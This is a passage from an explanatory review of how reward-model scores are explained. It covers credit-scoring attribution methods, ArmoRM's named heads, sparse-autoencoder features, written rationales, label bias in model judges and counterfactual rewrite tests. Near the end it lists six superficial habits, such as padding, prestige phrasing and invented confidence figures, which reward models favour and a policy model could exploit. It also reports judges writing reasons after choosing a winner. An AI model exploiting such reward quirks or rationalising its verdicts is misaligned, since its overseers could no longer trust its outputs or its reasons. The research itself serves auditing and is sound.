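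| How the tool chose four inputs | Complex models: neighbors approved (lower is better) | Complex models: approved after changes (higher is better) | Logistic model: neighbors approved | Logistic model: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools clearly beat LIME, which barely improved on random choice. On the simpler logistic model, SHAP did better on the neighbor test and LIME did better when the researchers changed the inputs, so which tool looks more faithful depends on the test. The conflict that Shanklin and colleagues proved in theory also shows up with ordinary tools and real data.

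The way a tool ranked inputs made a large difference. The successful SHAP tools listed the inputs that raised the applicant's risk the most. Other tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so something that strongly helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for rejection. With the worst of these, the model approved 24% of the neighbors. A labeler's interface could easily have the same flaw and list a response's biggest weakness as a reason it won.

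In the study, a list of four inputs also left out much of what drove a score. Even with the best tool, changing all four inputs got the complex models to approve only 15% of rejected applicants, partly because each of the 652 inputs has such a small effect. On average, two of the best SHAP tools agreed on only 1.8 of their four inputs, or about 2.3 when the researchers counted similar inputs, such as different measures of late payment, as the same. For the logistic model, the figures were 2.4 and 2.7.

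A tool can beat random choice without finding the most important inputs, and Blattner and Spiess say they can't confirm that any tool found them. They also couldn't test the last step, turning inputs into reason codes, because the data provider had hidden some of the input names. Companies may well have improved their tools since then. A tool can work acceptably on a simple model and do little better than chance on a complex one, and this is probably the result that carries over best to reward models.

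### Choosing the reference case

A lender using the Wells Fargo method also has to choose the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues describe several options. Lenders commonly use somebody with nearly the best possible values, though median values would arguably be more reasonable. The most helpful reference for an applicant is the closest point at which the model would approve them, but that point differs from person to person, so it could be hard to explain to customers.

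Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the notice narrows the choice of reference applicant. The notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone the lender would approve. The comparison in the official comments, with people who just passed, fits this purpose and also shows applicants what they lacked. On this view, the 75th-percentile applicant in the Wells Fargo illustration was too strong a reference, but the method would work just as well with a more suitable one.

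Even applicants near the pass mark differ a lot from one another. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026), Sudjianto (also one of the Wells Fargo researchers) and Burakov measured how much this matters, using models that combine many small decision trees. They simulated the credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk.

The simulated lender refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. The researchers grouped the inputs into six factors and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. They picked these people either at random or for their similarity to the applicant, judged by how the model's trees sorted them. Switching the lender's reference group from one to the other changed the top factor for 32% of refused applicants. Removing the model's errors by replacing it with the true risk formula changed the top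 factor for only about 7%.

The most dramatic change they found involved an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available credit.

| | Random people who just passed | Similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Share with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
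| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit explained none of the gap and delinquency came first. Everyone in the similar group had paid late too, but they used much less of their credit, so revolving credit came first. Both lists are correct, and Sudjianto and Burakov don't say which one the lender should send. The lender therefore has some room to pick the reason it would rather report.

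The same applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, which counted as a disadvantage of 0.40 when compared with the random group. The researchers had built in a rule that made newer histories less risky for people with high utilization. A notice listing only "length of credit history" would accurately name a factor the model used, but this applicant would almost certainly take it to mean that 24 years was too short.

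Labelers who compare two responses can use the other response as the reference when explaining a score. An auditor who wants to know why a single response scored 6 would have to choose an average response, a typical good one or the best available as the reference, and each choice could give a different top factor.

### An impossibility result

An attribution may not predict what a small change would do, even with a sensible reference case and a correct calculation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can be no better than random guessing at predicting this.

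The theorem has three main conditions. The attribution method must be complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the gap between the model's score and the reference score. It must also be linear, so that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the contribution its own function would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions. The model must also come from a flexible enough family, and neural networks easily qualify. Under these conditions, the theorem limits how well someone who knows only the attribution and the model's family can infer the model's behavior near the applicant. In the worst case, their rate of detecting a real effect and their rate of correctly ruling out an absent one add up to no more than 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

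An invented example with one input shows why. An applicant uses 80% of their available credit and the reference applicant uses 20%. In one model, risk rises steadily by 3 points between 20% and 80% utilization. In another, it rises by 4 points between 20% and 60%, then falls steadily by 1 point between 60% and 80%. Utilization's contribution is 3 points in both models, as completeness requires. But if the applicant cuts their utilization to 70%, their risk falls by half a point in the first model and rises by half a point in the second.

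Lenders can rule out the second model by requiring that risk never falls as utilization rises. Nair and colleagues recommend this kind of constraint where experts agree on the direction, and they applied it to six of their ten inputs, though not to utilization. With the constraint, following the advice to cut utilization can't raise the risk, but the risk could still be flat between 70% and 80%, so a cut within that range wouldn't lower it.

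The attribution of 3 is still correct, since utilization does account for that much of the gap. The theorem is also consistent with the Stanford results, because it concerns the worst case and the best SHAP tools did beat random choice on the models in that study. But it means that even a carefully computed attribution can't guarantee a correct prediction about a nearby change. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of deciding exactly what you want to know, changing the input accordingly and running the model again. Responsiveness scores, a newer alternative to top factors, do this for individual credit inputs.

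### When the input is text

Every credit applicant has a value for utilization, so it makes sense to replace one applicant's value with another's. But a reward model receives a prompt and a response as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so someone has to decide what counts as a factor before attributing the score to factors.

Single tokens are the most literal choice of factor, but computing exact Shapley values for them is impractical. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 factors manageable, which already requires around a million scores. A response of 300 tokens would require 2^300. Software can estimate the values from a sample of orders, with some error. Splitting a response into ten sentences would require only 1,024 scores, but a sentence might contain a correct fact, a polite phrase and some padding, and the attribution wouldn't separate them.

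The rival response is also hard to use as a reference, because a sentence in response A usually has no counterpart in response B to switch it with. Researchers can instead delete the sentence, replace it with a blank marker or have a language model rewrite it. These are different reference cases, and the credit simulation gives good reason to expect that they would sometimes produce different top factors.

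Deleting a word can also leave text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. If the score then drops, the word may have mattered, or the model may just give broken sentences lower scores. The credit example of an overdue amount without overdue accounts had the same problem, but it's harder to avoid in language, where almost every word interacts with its neighbors. In "this drug is not safe for children", removing "not" reverses the advice, and removing "for" breaks the sentence.

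Even if the attribution works and highlights an opening compliment, someone still has to decide whether the model rewarded friendliness, flattery or the extra length. This is the step from inputs to reason codes, which Blattner and Spiess couldn't test. A sentence leaves much more room for interpretation than an input called "accounts 30 days past due".

A developer could avoid this by starting with named features, as Revel and colleagues did when they regressed a reward model's scores on tags for 19 features. Shapley values would be easy to compute for a formula like theirs. But an ordinary reward model doesn't take the tags as inputs, so the values would be exact for the formula, and how well they described the reward model would depend on how closely the formula matched it.

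## Do a reward model's labelled scores and written reasons reflect how it decides?

A formula fitted to tags can only describe a reward model from the outside. Developers can instead build the model to compute its score from named qualities with a known formula, or have it write its reasons before it gives a verdict. Neither approach requires estimating an attribution afterward. But a score named "honesty" may measure something else, and a model can write a sensible reason that had no effect on its verdict.

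### Nineteen named scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that gives each response 19 scores and combines them. They took an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B, Meta's open language model, and left it unchanged while adding 19 linear formulas, called heads, that take the model's internal state at the end of a response as input. Using ratings from eight datasets, they trained each head to predict one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, honesty or code readability.

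A second, smaller network takes only the prompt as input and sets the heads' weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and a small one when someone wants help with math. The weights are the same for any two responses to a prompt, so response A's lead over response B is exactly the sum of one contribution from each head, as in the invented model that scored correctness, safety and length.

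Most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues corrected each head by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score. They chose the multiple so that the corrected score was no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. An interface could list either the original heads or the corrected ones, and the choice can reverse a reason. Suppose A leads B by 0.10 on the original helpfulness head and by 0.30 on verbosity, and the other heads are tied. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, and the correction subtracts half the verbosity score. The original helpfulness head then contributes 0.06 in favour of A, while the corrected head contributes 0.03 in favour of B.

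| What the interface lists | Helpfulness | Verbosity | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected heads | −0.03 | not listed | −0.03 |
| Original heads | +0.06 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The labeler reads in the first list that A lost on helpfulness, and in the second that A was more helpful but lost for being wordy. Both lists are exact, but the second is surely the better explanation, because the labeler can see the penalty and decide whether A deserved it.

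The heads' names can also mislead labelers if an interface drops their prefixes. The model's documentation, Wang, Xiong and colleagues' *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, uses each prefix to show the dataset behind the head, as in "helpsteer-helpfulness" and "ultrafeedback-helpfulness". Without the prefixes, "helpfulness" would appear twice, and "code-readability" would become "readability", which a labeler would probably take to be about prose.

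In the documentation's worked example, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest coefficient is "code-complexity", at 0.199, although the prompt has nothing to do with code. Verbosity follows at −0.109 and instruction-following at 0.079. The weighting network learned only to predict preferences, so it could use any head whose score helped, whatever the head was called. A head's contribution also depends on its score, so code complexity may not have decided anything here.

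### Which parts drive the total

Whether a labelled score drives the total is a separate question from whether its label is true. A head called "honesty" could dominate the total while really measuring a confident tone, or it could measure honesty perfectly but have a weight close to zero.

A labeler can't tell from a head's contribution to ArmoRM's total score what the total would be if the response were shorter. If a head has a coefficient of 0.2, raising its score by 0.1 raises the total by 0.02. But nobody can edit a response in a way that changes only one head's score, because all 19 heads use the same internal state. Cutting the padding from an answer would probably change its helpfulness and correctness scores as well as its verbosity score.

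In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found some evidence of this overlap. Nadaf worked out an internal direction in ArmoRM for each of four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. The similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

Nadaf also tested whether exact contributions predict effects deeper inside ArmoRM and another reward model, Skywork. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and the final score is essentially the sum of what these 64 components add. Nadaf computed each component's contribution, then replaced one component's activity while the model scored the preferred response with its activity on the rejected response, and measured how much the score changed.

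The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. It would be near 1 if components with large contributions also had large effects. On one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer contributed 5.60 points, more than any other, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping its counterpart in the first layer moved the score by 30.31 points, although that component's contribution was unremarkable.

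The early layers matter so much because everything after them works on their output. Nadaf thinks the late layers matter so little because parallel paths make up for the loss. So an exact sum can be a poor guide to what would happen if one of its terms changed.

This experiment used only three response pairs per model, and by default Nadaf's software replaces ArmoRM's changing weights with a plain average of the heads. The components are also unnamed parts of the network, so the result doesn't show that ArmoRM's labelled heads fail in the same way. Still, it gives an auditor a good reason to test a contribution by changing something before calling it a cause.

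### Checking whether a label is true

ArmoRM's benchmark results don't show whether its labels are accurate. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 83.6 for the model it was built on. Those figures are for the combined score, which could be high even if a head were badly named, because the weighting network could give that head little weight.

Checking whether each head scores people's preferred response higher can easily give the wrong answer about whether its label is accurate. Suppose a head measures wordiness perfectly, and people in some dataset usually pick the more concise response. Most of the time, the head will give their choice the lower score and look broken. A mislabeled head can also pass, because a response that is better in one respect is often better in others. A head called "honesty" that measures clear writing would do well on this test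 wherever the honest answers were also the clear ones.

A fairer test uses pairs that differ in only one quality, along with human ratings of that quality. The same head might pass this test and fail on ordinary preference data. An auditor who used only ordinary data could reject a sound head, while one who used only the structured test could trust the head too much, because labelers mostly see ordinary pairs, in which many qualities vary together.

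The synonyms example allows a very small check of this kind, since the response also had human ratings for five qualities.

| Quality | Human rating | ArmoRM's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.8 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.9 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.5 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.3 |

The predictions are all a little low but in roughly the right order, which is encouraging for those five labels. However, this is only one response, from the kind of dataset the heads were trained on. A head's label is most doubtful on unfamiliar material, as when a code-complexity head scores a list of adjectives.

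### Features that get their names afterward

ArmoRM's designers had to choose the 19 qualities it scores in advance. If the model gives extra credit for opening compliments and nobody anticipated that, it has no labelled score for them. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for such qualities without listing them first.

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. It learns by reconstructing the original list from those features. Because only a few features are active at once, each often corresponds to something a person can recognize.

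In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features. The Llama-3 8B version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response. The attribution is exact, as it is for ArmoRM, but a list of the top four factors could leave out 188 other active features. Credit models with 652 inputs had much the same problem.

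The features have no names at first, so Zhang and colleagues ran the finished model on a set of responses, collected the passages that activated each feature, and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. GPT-4o described feature 58353 as covering technical or analytical material, and the paper titles it "Calculations and programming". The three sample passages are the end of a chemistry calculation, a remark that an approach makes code reusable, and the end of a math problem. All three fit the title, but they also read like the closing lines of an answer. If the feature responded to tidy conclusions instead, giving "calculations and programming" as a reason would mislead a labeler.

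A feature's name is therefore a guess from examples, and a proper test would check it on new ones. Someone who knows only the name could predict which new passages will activate the feature, or write one passage that should activate it and one that shouldn't. Most published checks are less direct.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, picked 500 features at random from a reward model. GPT-4o and human annotators read the passages that activated each feature and rated its relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Their ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. This shows that GPT-4o interprets the passages much as people do, but both could agree that a feature concerns safety and still give it the wrong name.

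Shi, Xie and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the features. They used 32 safety features to rank training pairs, reversed the human choice on a small number of top-ranked pairs, and trained new reward models. The new models did much worse on safety and about as well on ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result by changing the weights of safety-related features in SARM, which shifted scores on the targeted data and had little effect elsewhere. So the features as a group are related to safety, but these results don't show that a single feature's name explains a single verdict, which is what a labeler needs to know.

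A list of features can be hard to interpret. *SparseRM* (2025) looked up names for the ten features that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four of the ten concerned whether a statement is correct. The list included "WRONG, untrue remarks", as one would hope, but also "negation or disagreement" and "joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The true answer to a question built around a myth often contradicts something, so a model could do well by rewarding disagreement. It might then do badly on questions where the popular belief is right.

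### Written reasons that match human ones

A generative reward model can explain its judgments in sentences instead of features. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such explanations contain the reasons a human expert gave. Most of the team works on Qwen, a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The researchers began with a dataset in which experts had compared two responses and explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, concrete points and dropped vague ones, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. The model under test had to list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another AI model then paired each human point with at most one of those reasons and scored each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the total match score divided by the number of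 human points, averaged over all cases.

In one case, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred response B and made four points:

- A never named the product.
- A used hashtags.
- A went over the limit.
- B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the expert's, including that at least two of A's ads were 110–120 characters long. None of o3-mini's reasons matched. It credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking whether the ads kept to the limit.

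The pattern also held across 19 language models. Their agreement with the human verdict varied little, from about 76% to 82%. Their rationale consistency varied much more, with o3-mini scoring almost 50% lower than o3, and even the best models reached only about 0.4. The scores are low partly because of the method. A model limited to five reasons can't score above 0.71 when the expert made seven points, and it gets no credit for a good reason that the expert missed.

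Two quite different AI models gave almost the same scores when used for matching. The tested models also ranked similarly on a separate set of creative writing examples that other annotators had labelled.

### Training only on the verdict

Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding correct verdicts and ignoring the reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested what this does to the reasons, and compared it with a reward that also depends on them:

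reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the model agrees with the human and 0 otherwise, so a model with the wrong verdict gets no credit for good reasons. The rationale score is higher when the reasons that match the expert's come early in the model's list. If the expert made four points and the model's first, second and fourth reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.69. If the second, fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.40.

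| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 94% | 45% | 99% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse. Remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" replaced specific evidence. In a preprint of the same paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often picks the winner first and then writes praise for it. A labeler who saw those reasons would learn very little about either response.

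Rewarding the reasons as well reversed the decline and improved the verdicts. The larger of the two trained models raised its average score on two difficult benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6%. When the researchers used this reward model to train a policy model, the policy model's creative writing score rose from 62% to 69%. Rationale consistency improved much less on creative writing, where the reward model had seen no human reasons in training. The method also needs experts to write down their reasons, which is expensive.

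Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean a right verdict with wrong reasons. AI safety researchers more often use the phrase for a model that behaves well in training to hide a different goal. The experiments don't show a model doing this, nor do they show that the listed reasons, good or bad, produced the verdicts.

The team's other results show that a model's reasons and verdict can easily conflict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to give verdicts that conflicted with its own reasoning. When they added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the reasons and verdict were inconsistent in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied them. Even at 0.9%, consistency means only that the reasons support the verdict, not that they decided it.

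### When a label changes the verdict

Finding out what causes a verdict requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the labels on summaries. They had the same language model write two equivalent summaries of each document, then asked five small open models which was better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

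The researchers then labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarizing software. The texts stayed the same, so the labels gave the judges no good reason to change their verdicts. The researchers tried three ways of asking for a judgment over 1,000 comparisons.

| What the judge had to do | Ties without labels | Shift toward the summary labelled as a language model's |
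|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 0% | 29–51 points |
| Consider four criteria, then decide and explain | 71–84% | 55–71 points |
| Write notes with quotations, score from the notes, then decide | 82–94% | 0–1 points |

With the plain prompt, Mistral-7B chose the summary in question 55% of the time without labels and 100% of the time with them. Its explanations could be about accuracy and fluency, even though the summary was equally accurate and fluent in both cases.

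Asking for criteria made the shift larger, partly because the judges had called most pairs ties, which left room for a larger shift. But the result also suggests that a list of respectable criteria doesn't stop a model from deciding on other grounds, and may give it more material for a justification.

It isn't clear that the judges simply favored whichever summary carried the language model label. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the plain-prompt judges still leaned toward the same summary according to one table, but moved away from it according to another. Uninformative badges also moved all five plain-prompt judges by roughly 20 to 50 points, four toward one summary and Qwen2.5-7B toward the other. Irrelevant labels can therefore change verdicts a great deal, in a direction that is hard to predict.

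In another test, the researchers padded one summary with repetition. This moved plain-prompt verdicts toward the padded version by only 4 to 11 points, but 30–55% of the explanations used language that fit the padding, such as describing length as detail. This is the same "length" and "thoroughness" problem, but here the model does the relabeling instead of an interface designer.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed drastically even when the verdict stayed the same, but that result is harder to trust. The distances they report between explanations are about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 means unrelated, which is implausible for two explanations of the same choice. The study also has no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and its judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models, or ones trained specifically as reward models, may be less easily swayed.

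The third method almost eliminated the shift. The judge had to finish its notes on the evidence before scoring anything and couldn't change them afterward, though bias could still affect what went into the notes. The judge called nearly every pair a tie, which was correct for these pairs, so the test doesn't show how well the method picks a winner when one response is better.

### Matching, predicting and causing

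Besides matching human reasons, an explanation can predict what a reward model will do. OpenAI tests this with ARGO, a method that searches for a written rubric describing an existing reward model. A separate AI judge follows the rubric, and the researchers measure how often the judge agrees with the reward model on new pairs. One of the best rubrics put relevance and concrete helpfulness first, then accuracy and presentation.

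A rubric that predicts well is useful to an auditor, but it can still be wrong about the cause. If longer answers in the data are usually more thorough, a judge told to reward thoroughness will agree with a model that rewards length, except on unusual pairs, such as those where the longer answer is full of repetition. Training rewards a policy model for producing such answers.

How much the real cause of a verdict matters depends on the labeler's job. Someone checking the verdict on the Tips ads can count the characters to check o3's claim that A's ads are too long. If the claim is true, it is a good reason to prefer B, even if o3 chose B for its neat headings. A reason that cites evidence is valuable here because the labeler can check it against the responses, unlike a vague reason such as "more detailed".

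An auditor has to know whether the character count or the headings determined the verdict, because a model that rewards headings will keep rewarding them when the ads are too long. The written reason can't show which it was, no matter how closely it matches the expert's. To find out, the auditor would have to remove the headings, leave the ads unchanged, and get a new verdict.

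## Do counterfactual explanations predict how a reward model will behave?

Scoring those ads again without their headings would be a counterfactual test, and it would show whether the headings caused that one verdict. Counterfactuals are less dependable for predicting how the reward model will score other responses, which an auditor also needs to know. A change that raises one response's score can lower another's, and even the best explainer trained on counterfactual tests writes reasons that pass them only about half the time.

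### Rewriting one quality at a time

With a credit model, a program can raise an applicant's income a little at a time until the decision changes. Politeness isn't a number that a program can adjust in a response, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the response to be more or less polite, then score the new version with the reward model. The reward model's preference between two responses flips if the rewritten winner scores below the original loser, or if the rewritten loser scores above the original winner.

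Jiang and colleagues, mostly from the bank J.P. Morgan, did this with a fixed list of 15 qualities, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness and verbosity. For each quality, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in both responses and rewrote each response around them, making the winner worse and the loser better. Each comparison therefore produced 30 rewrites.

The study measured coverage, the share of comparisons in which at least one rewrite flipped the reward model's preference. The table shows the share in which one rewrite made the winning response lose and another made the losing response win. Each dataset supplied 150 comparisons.

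| Dataset | Rewrites along 15 qualities | Random rewrites by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 22% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% |

Responses in HelpSteer2 run to about 800 words, so editing a few phrases seldom changes the reward model's verdict. A labeler who checks long answers would therefore often get a counterfactual explanation for only one of the two responses, or for neither. Semifactuals, the rewrites that leave the verdict unchanged, were easier to find. Both responses had at least one in 74–90% of comparisons.

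The flips also showed that two reward models can agree for different reasons. In one comparison, both gave the higher score to a response that protected the privacy of a phone number's owner. One model's ranking flipped when GPT-4o made that response less appropriate in tone or more or less assertive. The other's flipped only when the rewrite affected sensitive content or informativeness, which seems a much sounder basis for the same ranking.

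All three models in the main experiments were small, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues later tried two models with 8 billion parameters on a response that declined to help someone bet on dog fights. Inserting "the hell" raised the response's score from one of these larger models. They then collected 110 similar pairs, and that model scored the rude version higher in only 30% of them. The other large model did so in 15%, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model in 75%. The first example was genuine, but predicting from it that the larger model would score rude responses higher would have been wrong for most of the other pairs.

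### What else did the rewrite change?

GPT-4o was instructed both to change one quality of the winning answer and to make it worse than its rival, so a flip attributed to "clarity" could come from some other damage to the answer.

A rewriter can also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) showed this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. The first letter should hardly affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos. They then asked it to change the first letter back to a vowel.

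| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because neither has typos.

RATE applies this second comparison to a whole dataset. Let R be the reward model's score, Re(y, 1) a rewrite of response y that has the quality, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated effect for each response is:

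- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)), if y has the quality
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if y lacks it

The average of these differences is the estimated effect of the quality on the score.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is right, given enough data, under two main assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that adds pleasantries when it lengthens a response, but not when it shortens one, would violate this assumption. Second, the side effects must change the score by the same amount whatever else the text contains, so a typo must lower the score as much in a positive review as in a negative one. Neither assumption will hold exactly for a large neural network. Still, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos to the reviews, while the single-rewrite estimate moved away from the true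 value.

The correction also mattered on real reward models. A simple comparison of average scores for long and short responses gave much larger length effects than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. However, *One Bias After Another* held correctness fixed and still found length effects in all five reward models, though in different directions. An older model, one of the small ones that Jiang and colleagues used, gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A general claim that reward models favor long answers is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model will behave.

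RATE suits an auditor better than a labeler because an average over thousands of responses doesn't explain a single verdict. Even the average can depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the quality. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they ranked the 15 qualities by how often each one flipped a verdict. The rankings for making winners worse and making losers better had little in common, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.49. So even if a factual error would have made response A lose, better facts wouldn't necessarily have made response B win.

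### Training a model to give better reasons

RewardExplainer, the method from He and colleagues, starts without a fixed list of qualities, so it can identify preferences that nobody anticipated. It trains a small language model to propose reasons why one response in a pair won, given both responses and the winner. Each reason must be a single behavior that a small edit could add or remove, such as restating an equation before solving it.

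The small model first learned the format from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o. It then proposed several sets of reasons for each of 4,000 new pairs. Another AI model ran the two tests that most of GPT-4o's reasons had failed, adding each behavior to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. The researchers then trained the small model to favor reasons that passed both tests over an equal number that hadn't. It can now explain a new pair without rewriting the responses.

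He and colleagues tested it on 300 unseen pairs, with three reasons for each. These are the results for a reward model called FsfairX.

| Source of the reasons | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both | Pointed to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 15 qualities | 27% | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% | 75% |
| RewardExplainer, before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
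| RewardExplainer, after | 65% | 59% | **48%** | **92%** |

The feedback from the reward model clearly made the difference, since the explainer was no better than its teacher before receiving it. The 48% is the best result among nine combinations of reward model and explainer, and the other eight ranged from 38% to 45%. On another reward model, RM-Mistral, three training runs gave 43–44%, about 6 points more than GPT-4o.

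RewardExplainer's reasons also scored higher for quality on FsfairX, at 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.29 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for the fixed list. GPT-5-mini, rather than human labelers, rated whether the reasons separated the two responses, had the right scope, and described the difference in the right direction. Reasons could meet all three criteria and still not help a person find mistakes.

### How 48% and 92% can both be true

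The two figures come from different questions. For the 92%, an AI judge saw the two responses and one reason, and chose the response that the reason favored. The judge's choice counted as correct if the reward model had preferred the same response. The explainer had written the reason for this same pair, already knowing which response the reward model preferred.

Suppose response A is correct and has headings, while B is wrong and has none. A judge given the reason "uses headings" would pick A, which counts as a correct prediction. But if the reward model scored A higher only because it was correct, deleting the headings wouldn't lower A's score, and the reason would fail the removal test. Any visible difference between the responses can lead the judge to a correct prediction, whether or not it affected the score. If both percentages cover the same reasons, at least 43 in every 100 led the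 judge to the right response but failed one or both of the edit tests.

Passing both tests is also fairly easy, because scores only have to move in the right direction, by any amount. In one pair, the task was to sort animals into predators and prey, and the winner led by 3.68 points. The reason "clarifies ambiguous categories with explanations" passed, although adding that behavior raised the loser's score by only 0.30. The loser was still far behind, so this edit is only a semifactual. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of reasons would pass both tests. The fixed list did worse than that, perhaps because some of its qualities allowed no suitable edit and counted as failures.

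The edits can also change more than the reason being tested, and RewardExplainer does not use RATE's second rewrite. In one example, the question was why cattle can fly, and the losing response was a muddled answer that half-suggested they had wings. To test the reason "directly answers the question", the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The edit made the response more direct but also clearly correct. When the rewriter moved the answer to the end of the winning response, which was correct before and after the edit, the score fell by only 1.31.

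Requiring a reason to pass in both directions offers some protection against a rewriter that always tidies up the text. Tidying tends to raise scores, which helps a reason pass when the rewriter adds a behavior but makes the reason fail when the rewriter removes one.

A labeler can infer from the 92% figure that the stated difference is probably in the text, and could confirm this by reading. The 48% figure implies roughly even odds that the score responds to that difference as claimed. Neither figure shows that the difference decided the verdict or should have affected it. An interface could improve the odds by running both edits before it displays a reason and showing how far each one moved the score.

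Even then, the labeler has to check the answer itself. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The winning response gives numbered steps and arrives at 24, while the losing response gives only the answer 4. The reason "Provides a step-by-step explanation" passed both tests easily, and removing the steps lowered the winning response's score by 3.59 points. This reason appears faithful and sounds like a good one for preferring an answer, but the steps are wrong.

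### Six habits and how to train them away

An auditor can check many such reasons for signs of reward hacking. He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. From the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice, they kept only the reasons that passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then sorted these reasons into six superficial habits. The researchers illustrate each habit by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", an answer to someone whose AI model scored 68% before an update.

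| Habit the reward model favored | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer after "In other words" |
| Polished prestige style | Says "anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the 68% figure from the question |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall, which nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
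| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

These are far more specific than "length" or "style". A labeler could check a response for them without special tools, and a policy model could exploit them just as easily.

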